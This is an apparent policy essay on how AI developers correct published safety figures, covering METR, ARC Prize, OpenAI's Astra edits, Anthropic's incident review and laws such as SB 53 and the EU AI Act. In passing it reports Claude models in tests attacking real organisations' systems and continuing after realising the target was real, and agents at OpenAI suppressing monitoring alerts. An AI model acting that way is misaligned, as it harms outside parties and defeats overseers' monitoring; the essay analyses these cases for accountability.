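A shallow curve exaggerates the horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. A curve through that point with a slope of 1 falls to 50% at 8 hours, while one with a slope of 0.8 reaches 50% at about 11.3 hours. Strong models fail few of METR's tasks, so there is little data to constrain the far end of the curve. METR (2026) explained on March 20 that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

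METR did not name the person who found the mistake. It announced the correction on X and in one line of its update log, and listed it among its recent work in its *Progress Report* (2026). In the log, METR wrote that it had fixed a "regularization mistake" but did not give the size of the effect. The March 20 post included the formula and a chart of every model's horizon before and after the fix.

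In the same post, METR tried other reasonable curves, some of which lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Both effects were larger than that of the error, but METR rightly did not revise its published figures for either reason. The standard curve and the full task set were defensible choices that readers knew about, while the penalty was a mistake. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the old figure was wrong, but it should affect how prominently a correction is announced.

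Whether the 20% correction was material depends on how the figures are used. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so the correction looks minor for any one model. It would also have had little effect on the trend. If only the newest horizons fell by 20%, a doubling time of 89 days measured over two years would lengthen to about 93. But if a company had promised stronger security for any model with a horizon above ten hours, a correction from eleven hours to about nine would mean the promise no longer applied.

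### Faulty scores and faulty questions

ARC Prize changed a headline result soon after it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In the original version of its paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score of any frontier model, 0.37%. In an April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score, 0.50%.

The change did not affect the main finding, that the best models scored near zero on a test that people could complete. It did change which company's model came first, so a company that had advertised its lead would have had to stop. Readers can't tell from the two percentages alone whether ARC Prize had made a mistake or adopted a different scoring rule. The reason for a revision should therefore appear beside the new score, even when both scores are close to zero.

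In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Errors in a test affect every published score on it. If only the answer key was wrong, the tester can re-grade any answers it has stored. If the question was wrong, the tester has to run the model again, which is impossible once the developer has withdrawn the model.

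The new version number lets readers see which scores can be compared. OpenAI labelled its results "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)" when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Faults like these would be more serious in a test of dangerous capability, because a wrong answer key would mark correct solutions as failures and make the model look less dangerous than it was.

### Edits to the Astra launch post

OpenAI changed its figures for Astra several times in just over a day. Forlini (2026) reconstructed the edits from Internet Archive snapshots in a Fortune article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

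| Figure in OpenAI's post | First snapshot, September 3 | Later version | Evening of September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

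The comparisons changed more than you would expect from the individual figures. Astra first appeared to hallucinate (state false things as fact) about a third as often as Sol, and then about a fifth as often. Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then fell to 14.6 because Fable 5.1's reported score changed.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact snapshot, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimate of available performance. It had also taken the post down for a while on launch day. It would not disclose why, but said the reasons were unrelated to the figures.

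The 11.5% ExploitBench figure is the easiest to classify. It came from a reasoning level that customers could not use with Sol, so it was an error if the table was meant to show available performance. OpenAI was considering returning to 5.5% for this reason.

The hallucination rates are harder to judge. Anka Reuel and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy told Fortune that Astra's system card did not give the number of test items. Two runs of the same model could easily produce 4.2% and 2% on a 200-item test but rarely would on a 1,000-item test, where a different setting or a mistake would be a more likely cause. OpenAI's return to the original figures suggests that it no longer trusted the lower ones, but its general explanation does not account for the changes in this metric.

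Reuel and Hardy pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and publish the most flattering result. The edits do not prove that OpenAI did this. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a healthcare test, and companies usually take rivals' scores from public leaderboards, so some of the changes may have come from a different source. A draft sent to journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the live post listed it as 99.9%. Those figures match ARC Prize's scores for Astra at maximum and high reasoning effort, and OpenAI's post said that it used the best score at any effort. OpenAI may have been applying that rule, in which case a one-line note would have explained the change.

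Silent edits also don't reach people who have already copied a figure. Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9% in the later versions. When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 that month, it listed Astra at 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a figure it may have taken from OpenAI's post. A competitor who had copied the table a day earlier could have published several figures that OpenAI had since abandoned.

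Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores changed so close to a launch, since the model and test settings are often still changing then. He wants companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a number. OpenAI had been more open about mistakes at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes Sam Altman's admission on Reddit that the bar charts in the livestream and numbers on another slide were wrong. OpenAI also fixed the charts in its launch post.

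### Anthropic's fourth incident

Anthropic corrected both a count and an explanation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's later, longer assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to September 9, raised the count to four.

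Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. The set contained an attack from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic notified the affected parties.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, so the extra incident came from filling a gap in the original search. The larger set included many transcripts from tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so comparing three incidents in 141,000 runs with four in 481 million doesn't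 show that incidents were rarer than people had thought.

The date of the earliest incident also changed from April to January. In the letter from Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress had relied on the April date Anthropic gave them when they criticised the company for missing an attack for roughly three months. The January attack went unnoticed for about seven months. A company should send the correction directly to anyone who received the old figure in an official answer.

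The new explanation matters more than the extra incident. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. By September, the company had concluded that the models had also shown two forms of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued their task recklessly.

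Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The reruns also weakened one of July's reassuring findings. Anthropic had reported that its newest model stopped once it realised its target was real, but in most of the reruns that model kept attacking.

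The misconfiguration is still part of the explanation, since Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been sealed. But readers of the July post would have looked for better test infrastructure. After the September post, they would also want changes to how the company trains its models.

The count was an error under the accounting definitions, because the missed transcripts existed in July and the search was supposed to cover them. The change of explanation is mostly a change in estimate, because the reruns were new evidence, but it also partly corrects an error. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and its July explanation already had that weakness.

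The January attack was already in Anthropic's logs when the company published its first Risk Report in February. Whether that report was wrong or only later became outdated depends on whether Anthropic should have searched those logs by then. IAS 8 applies the same test to financial information, but there is no settled answer for AI companies. After September 2026, it would be hard for a developer to argue that it couldn't reasonably be expected to check its test logs for real attacks.

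Anthropic announced the change better than most. It quoted its old position, explained why it had abandoned that position, and described how the first search had failed. The July post already had a dated note about a trivial correction to the name of an evaluation. Readers who find that post through a search engine need a similar note at the top with a link to the September assessment.

The timing was less satisfactory. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August, but its August 31 update still referred to three incidents caused by the misconfiguration, along with a separate one that UK AISI had reported from its own testing. Although Anthropic may not yet have confirmed the fourth attack, two sentences saying that the search had been incomplete and that the count might rise would have been enough to warn people relying on that count.

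### Existing policies

No standing rule seems to have required any of these corrections. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described, but not to correct test results. In the July post, Anthropic promised to update that page if any details changed. It has since announced a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. Those criteria could naturally include a rule on corrections.

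OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework cover dangerous capabilities and the safeguards needed for them, but neither appears to require the company to correct a published result.

A duty to report changes in practice is no substitute for a duty to correct earlier results. A developer could truthfully announce in June that it had improved its grader without disclosing that the 1.2% in its March report was wrong.

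METR (2026) used a simple test of materiality when reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It promised to publish an updated review if Anthropic's revised version contained changes that "materially affect our opinions". Under this test, a change matters if it affects the reviewer's conclusions, regardless of its size. The test works for METR partly because METR does not sell the model, but a developer judging its own mistakes needs a less flexible one.

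### A rule for corrections

A developer should begin a correction when it has credible evidence that a published figure does not match the described method, or that the developer overlooked facts it already had. The evidence can come from staff, an auditor or anyone else. A new model's better score is not a reason for correction, and neither is a harder test. If the developer's records are too poor to show whether a figure changed because of an error or a new method, it should treat the change as an error, so that it can't use poor records as an excuse.

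Every confirmed error deserves a correction, but only a material one needs a separate announcement. An error in a safety metric should count as material if the correct figure would:

- cross a limit the developer had announced;
- have affected a decision about releasing the model or its safeguards;
- change a risk rating or the stated cause of an incident;
- reverse a trend or ranking that the developer had drawn attention to.

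The developer should also announce a percentage above which it will treat any error as material, as companies do when they report emissions. It should add up small errors, since five in the same direction can matter more than one large one. It should treat any deliberate misstatement as material, whatever its size. Errors that aren't material can go in a dated changelog like the one Anthropic keeps for its Fable 5 system card.

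The SEC's four-business-day deadline for Form 8-K is a sensible model for the warning, and the corrected figure could follow within 30 days. But the SEC's deadline runs from when a company concludes that its accounts are unreliable, so under the same rule a developer could delay the warning by continuing to investigate. The developer should therefore have at most 30 days from the first credible report of an error to confirm or reject it. If it needs longer, it should mark the figure as under review.

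A company that corrects a figure has to keep the old one visible beside the new one, with the date of the change, even in launch posts and on live results pages. Readers should not need the Internet Archive to find out what the company claimed earlier. The two versions of METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, both still online, are a good model.

The developer also has to recompute every comparison that used the wrong figure and check other results that the same fault may have affected. Finally, it should explain what went wrong and who noticed. Readers will trust its other figures more if its own staff found the mistake in a routine check than if a journalist did.

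### Restating the invented figure

For the invented example, the notice might read as follows.

> On July 6 we corrected the harmful-answer rate in our March report from 1.2% (12 of 1,000 prompts) to 2.0% (20 of 1,000; 95% interval 1.3% to 3.1%). Our grader had passed eight answers that began with a refusal and then gave practical help. We re-graded the transcripts after an auditor obtained a higher rate. The corrected rate is above our release limit of 1.5%, so we have reopened the release decision. We ask readers not to rely on the 0.8% in our June report, which used the same grader, until we have re-graded it. Both original reports remain available with this notice attached.

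The error is material because the correct figure, 2.0%, crosses the release limit. Although 2.0% lies inside the 0.7% to 2.1% interval that the developer published in March, that interval accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, not for grading errors. Both counts describe the same 1,000 answers, so the choice of prompts can't explain the eight that the grader missed.

A developer that corrects the March figure may forget that the June figure could have the same error. The grader missed 8 of 20 harmful answers in March, or 40%. If it missed the same share in June, it found 8 of about 13, and the true rate was about 1.3%. Correcting only the March figure would show a fall from 2.0% to 0.8% between the two models, an improvement of 60%. Correcting both would show an improvement of about a third, about the same as before the corrections. Correcting only one figure can therefore make the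 comparison less accurate. The 13 is only an estimate, so the developer has to re-grade the June transcripts to get the real count.

The auditor's 3.0% should be reported separately from this correction, as the first result in a new series for longer conversations with its own version number. The developer should also run the March and June models through the new test. If either model is no longer available, its entry in the table should be left blank rather than filled with a converted score.

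After its incidents, Anthropic similarly built a misconfigured hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits, and tested Mythos 5 and newer models on it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Testing the older model provided the baseline needed to judge whether 30% was an improvement.

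The wording of the original claim can change this analysis. If the March report had described 1.2% as the rate for single prompts, the longer test would not affect that claim. If it had said that the model "gives harmful answers 1.2% of the time", readers could reasonably have applied the figure to ordinary use, including long conversations, and the developer would have to correct the claim as well as the count.

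### Would companies stop looking for errors?

The main objection to strict rules is that they punish the wrong companies. A developer that rereads its old transcripts will find mistakes, publish notices and get bad press, while a rival that never looks will have a clean record. Staff who know that an error would reopen a release decision may also find reasons not to investigate it. This danger is real, and it is greatest when a correction would hurt the developer most, such as when the model is already earning money.

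One way to encourage corrections is to make the penalty for hiding or delaying one much worse for a company than the consequences of issuing it. Regulators and customers could treat an error that a company finds and reports promptly as a normal part of testing. But corrections still need some consequences, because a company could otherwise publish a flattering figure on launch day, when many people are reading, and correct it three weeks later, when few are. The correction notice itself should carry no penalty, but the company must still remake any release decision that depended on the wrong figure.

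Companies will also try to classify errors in whichever way has the mildest consequences for them. In 2022, the SEC adopted a rule under which listed companies must recover bonuses that executives earned on misstated results, even if nobody was at fault. The rule covers the quiet "little r" revisions as well as full restatements, so executives can't protect their bonuses by choosing the quieter form. A rule for safety metrics could apply the same consequences whether a developer called the change an error, an update or a fix.

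A public record of all corrections, stating whether each mistake had made the model look safer or more dangerous, would also help. If both kinds of mistake were equally likely, the chance that ten independent mistakes would all make the model look safer is 1 in 1,024. Ten such mistakes in a row would therefore suggest that the company checks unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones before publishing. They would not prove it, because auditors may search harder for flattering errors and so find more.

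The strongest answer to the objection is to make the search for errors compulsory. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it had to assemble transcripts for METR, and the developer in the invented example found its eight missed answers because an auditor's result forced it to look. If every scheduled report included an outside re-grading of part of the previous one, a company could no longer keep a clean record by not checking. Each report would also state how much the graders had re-read, so readers could judge how thorough the search was. The invented test is small enough that one person, spending two minutes on each answer, could re-read all 1,000 in about 33 hours.

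## Whether regular disclosure needs a legal duty

Hardly anyone outside an AI company can make it check its old results. Anthropic sets its own reporting schedule, and OpenAI's outside assessors work under contracts that OpenAI was free to refuse.

A law could set publication dates, punish false statements, or require a company to publish results, submit to outside checks, or correct old figures. The laws passed since 2025 deal mostly with publishing and false statements, and much less with dates and corrections.

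### The case for leaving it to companies

Tests go out of date faster than legislatures can amend statutes. If a legislature had written CORE-Bench into law in 2024, companies would have been reporting results on a saturated test fifteen months later. METR changed its time-horizon tests in January 2026 and corrected a mistake in the calculation 33 days later. A legal duty to publish a bad metric also takes up a company's staff time.

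This is a good argument against naming particular tests in a statute, but a weaker one against requiring publication. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, accepts that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules but concludes that mandated transparency is the right place to start.

Companies have also published more than the law required. California requires summaries of risk assessments when a model comes out, and Anthropic also disclosed information about an unreleased model in its August Risk Report. But Anthropic's first Risk Report appeared in February 2026, weeks after the California law took effect, and the company had described its 2025 pilot as practice for possible future obligations. Nobody knows how much it would have published if it hadn't expected a law. On its voluntary commitments page, Anthropic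 lists its own safety policy together with the framework it wrote to comply with California's law, and notes that the schemes it has joined overlap considerably.

A third worry is that legal liability makes companies less candid. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Because of this, lawyers at AI companies may advise their clients to disclose less, and a company with no duty to report can follow that advice.

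That last point can also support a legal duty. If only volunteers disclose their failures, only volunteers hand evidence to their opponents.

### The case for a duty

Companies can withdraw voluntary promises, and several have. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A pledge to publish is easier to keep than a pledge to pause development, but companies can abandon it just as easily.

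A company that corrects its results can also lose customers to a rival that never rereads its transcripts. If both companies had to have their results re-graded in the same way, the honest one would lose much less by correcting its results first.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, Anthropic commits to hosting embedded evaluators but will slow development only if the whole industry does. A company could come to take the same view of disclosure, and publish its safety metrics only if the rest of the industry does.

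Financial pressure is also growing. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. Anthropic guards against misleading redactions partly by letting at least 200 employees read each Risk Report in full. After the company went public, nearly 600 of its employees held stock options worth more than $100 million each, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). They may well still speak up, but they could lose a lot of money if a safety report frightens investors.

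### Grading the companies

Two attempts to grade AI companies give some evidence on how well voluntary disclosure works. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing |
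|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- |

Eight of these companies had also received grades in the winter 2025 edition. Since then, Meta's grade has risen, four companies' grades have fallen and three have stayed the same. The new edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could have fallen without any change in its behaviour.

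Information sharing is one of the higher-scoring areas for most companies in the index, and none of them fails it. The three leaders get a B- or higher, though no law requires most of what they publish. The other six get a D+ or lower, so voluntary disclosure has worked for about a third of the companies.

Mistral, a French company, came last. It is subject to the European Union's AI Act, one of the stricter AI laws in the world, which shows that having a law doesn't guarantee a good record. Mistral's result isn't a fair test of enforcement, though, because the Commission's power to fine companies like it was due to begin only in August 2026, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. The institute also found that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that the law does get companies to write documents.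 It found that these documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

A safety framework is the document in which a company explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

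Scores on independent checking were particularly low. Seven of the twelve companies got 0% for involving internal audit, meaning staff who check the company's own work and don't report to the people who did it. These companies had not promised even internal audit, which is cheaper and less intrusive than letting in outsiders. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also 0%.

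Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions with no clear explanation. Many companies don't publish a log of changes, so outsiders have to compare the versions to notice what changed.

Both studies grade companies largely on what the companies write about themselves, which is an obvious weakness. Stelling and colleagues warn that a written commitment may not match practice and that they scored only whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A company that does careful work will therefore score badly if it writes little about it, and a company can score well because it has good writers. In the Future of Life Institute's index, one of the indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the five companies that answered are the top five overall. Z.ai, which answered, beat Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, by 0.01 points.

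The two studies show which companies have promised and disclosed more, and that some promises have been scaled back. Neither checked whether any published safety percentage was correct.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators dropped the most disputed parts of the older bill, such as a compulsory "kill switch". They also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general write detailed rules.

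The 2025 text imposes its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

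The law also requires companies to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is close to what advocates of a fixed schedule want, since it would cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2 that never goes on sale. But the summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the reports that companies must publish are due at each release.

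SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can enforce the law against a company, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in $1 million of revenue about every ten and a half minutes, based on its November figures.

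In the invented example, the developer published 1.2% in March and discovered in July that the right figure was 2.0%. The rule covers this figure only if it concerns catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines by reference to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A test about biological weapons falls within that definition, but one about illegal drugs probably doesn't. Even if the figure is covered, the March statement broke no rule because the developer made it in good faith. After discovering the error, the developer can no longer repeat 1.2% in good faith, but SB 53 doesn't require it to correct the March report. No court appears to have decided whether leaving the report online unchanged breaks the law.

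Companies have to be more open about changes in policy than about changes in results. If a developer materially alters its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

A developer could close the gap itself by promising in its framework to correct published results, and SB 53 would make that promise enforceable. But this also gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation of a framework, and that companies often write that they "may consider" an action or will take it "as appropriate". Such vague wording makes a framework hard to violate. Anthropic keeps the framework it wrote for California separate from its more ambitious voluntary policy, so it can break a promise in the voluntary policy without necessarily breaking the law.

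Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to find out whether companies comply, and so depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has at least shown that he will sue. His office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). He is suing under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which are both much older and broader than SB 53 (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, which could cost it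 far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it had been open about the incident. If he wins on the claim that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, companies will know that general consumer law already covers false safety claims. But a court can't use that law to set a reporting date for the whole industry.

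### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version follows SB 53 closely, but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. It does not appear to add a duty to correct published results.

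Illinois has gone further in requiring checks. Its SB 315 will require developers to have their compliance independently audited every year from 2028, according to *United States*, an overview of the new rules by the lawyer Tam. These audits may not check the accuracy of published numbers. The auditor would have to report a wrong percentage only if publishing it broke the law or the company's own framework.

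The European Union's rules come closest to a duty to restate. The AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a company can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way. A signatory writes a Model Report before putting a model on the market and sends the report to the EU's AI Office. For its most capable models, it then provides an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a stronger one is due within a month.

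A signatory must also update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include a serious incident, a material change in what the model can do, and signs that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. Each update comes with a version number, a date, and a changelog that explains what changed and why. In the invented example, the move from 1.2% to 2.0% would probably require an update, because the developer had justified the release on the basis that the figure was under 1.5%, while a correction from 1.2% to 1.3% probably wouldn't.

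The AI Office receives all this in full. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Most readers may therefore never see the corrections that the European rule requires.

| Duty | When | Who receives it | Rule on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | At each release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | None |
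| SB 53 internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The state, in confidence | None specific to errors; written updates as appropriate |
| SB 53 safety framework | Review at least once a year | The public | Publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| SB 53 incident report | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state, in confidence | The company may file an amended report |
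| EU Model Report | Before release, then usually every six months for the most capable models | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Update if the safety case is materially undermined, with a changelog |
| EU serious-incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Follow-up reports until the incident is resolved |

The maximum European penalty is also much higher. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. Thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 as $35 billion. Three per cent of that is just over $1 billion, about a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

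### Trust but verify

The reasoning behind SB 53 goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which took "trust but verify" as its motto and was written by experts Newsom convened after his veto. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains this reasoning. Governments face a dilemma over evidence, because regulating early may lock in ineffective rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use. Because companies know most about the technology, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check their claims.

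The report's contributors have inside knowledge of the field, and some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the SB 53 filings. They call the law a first step and want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

They also identify choices that California has yet to settle, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for safety metrics. A framework that promised only "rigorous evaluation" would leave little to verify, but one could instead name the tests a company will repeat, how often it will repeat them, and the conditions for a correction.

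California has been slower to check AI developers' claims than to accept them, but it is catching up. In 2026 it passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These laws should help with the shortage of trustworthy auditors, but a register doesn't oblige developers to hire anyone on it.

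Recommendations that Newsom released on November 18 would create that obligation. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Officials could also order a shutdown in an emergency and limit how far companies use AI to build new AI. Wiblin concedes in his enthusiastic commentary, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, that none of this is law yet. The legislature was due back on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

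### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, mentions internal controls and an outside auditor or evaluator, but nobody can take a company to court for ignoring it. A signatory that stopped publishing safety figures would face only criticism.

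The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require the leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), which cites an earlier Politico story. That support is useful, though it is also consistent with OpenAI's interests, because a company that already has embedded evaluators gains if its rivals must have them too. In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that outside testers can't change what a company does unless the law also provides measurement standards, a way to report failed checks and a duty to fix them.

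Neither this bill nor any of the other federal proposals in Tam's overview had become law by late November. A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to be reintroduced. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives to override a veto from President Trump, who opposes binding rules. For the next two years, a general duty to publish safety results is more likely to come from the states and Europe than from the federal government.

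### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. It raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. OpenAI filed a confidential draft in June (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026)) but has not filed publicly, and may list its shares in 2027.

American securities law doesn't require a listed company to publish safety tests, but it does punish misleading statements, mainly in two ways. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement for a public offering misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Rule 10b-5 covers statements made at other times in connection with buying or selling shares, which could include a system card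 or a blog post if investors would rely on it. Investors suing under this rule have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The rule also applies to sales of shares in private companies such as OpenAI.

Opinions such as "the risk is low" get only limited legal protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis for that opinion which a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Investors might have a case, for example, if a company called a risk low without mentioning its own researchers' warning that its tests couldn't detect the danger.

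Many courts also recognise a duty to correct a statement that was false when the company made it. Under that rule, a listed developer has a correction duty that SB 53 does not impose. Courts disagree about whether a company must also update a statement that was true at the time and later became outdated. The difference between correcting and updating is roughly the accountants' distinction between an error and a change in estimate.

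But the duty exists to protect investors, and a safety figure can matter to the public without affecting the share price. In the invented example, a correction to 2.0% would be material to investors if it forced the company to withdraw its best-selling model. If the company had never announced a release limit, the same correction might leave its revenue unchanged, and investors would have little to sue over. The rule that gives companies four business days to announce that their past accounts are unreliable covers only financial statements.

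Anthropic's prospectus shows the kind of disclosure the law does produce. It devotes 93 of 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The company warns that progress could outrun its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*) and that safeguards may be circumvented or inadvertently disabled (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Courts have let investors sue companies for warning that something might happen when it already had, and Anthropic's biological weapons filters had already been off in its contractors' chats. But Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed this to the public in August, which gives it some legal protection because investors would find it hard to argue that it misled them.

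These are warnings about what could go wrong, which readers can't track from quarter to quarter as they can a failure rate. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calls for a second kind of prospectus, for the public. The website The State of AI argues that securities law assumes the worst outcome is a financial loss. It adds that blunt language about danger gives every future plaintiff a signed admission, while mild language may contradict what the company's own researchers say in public. Thezvi thinks Anthropic played the danger down.

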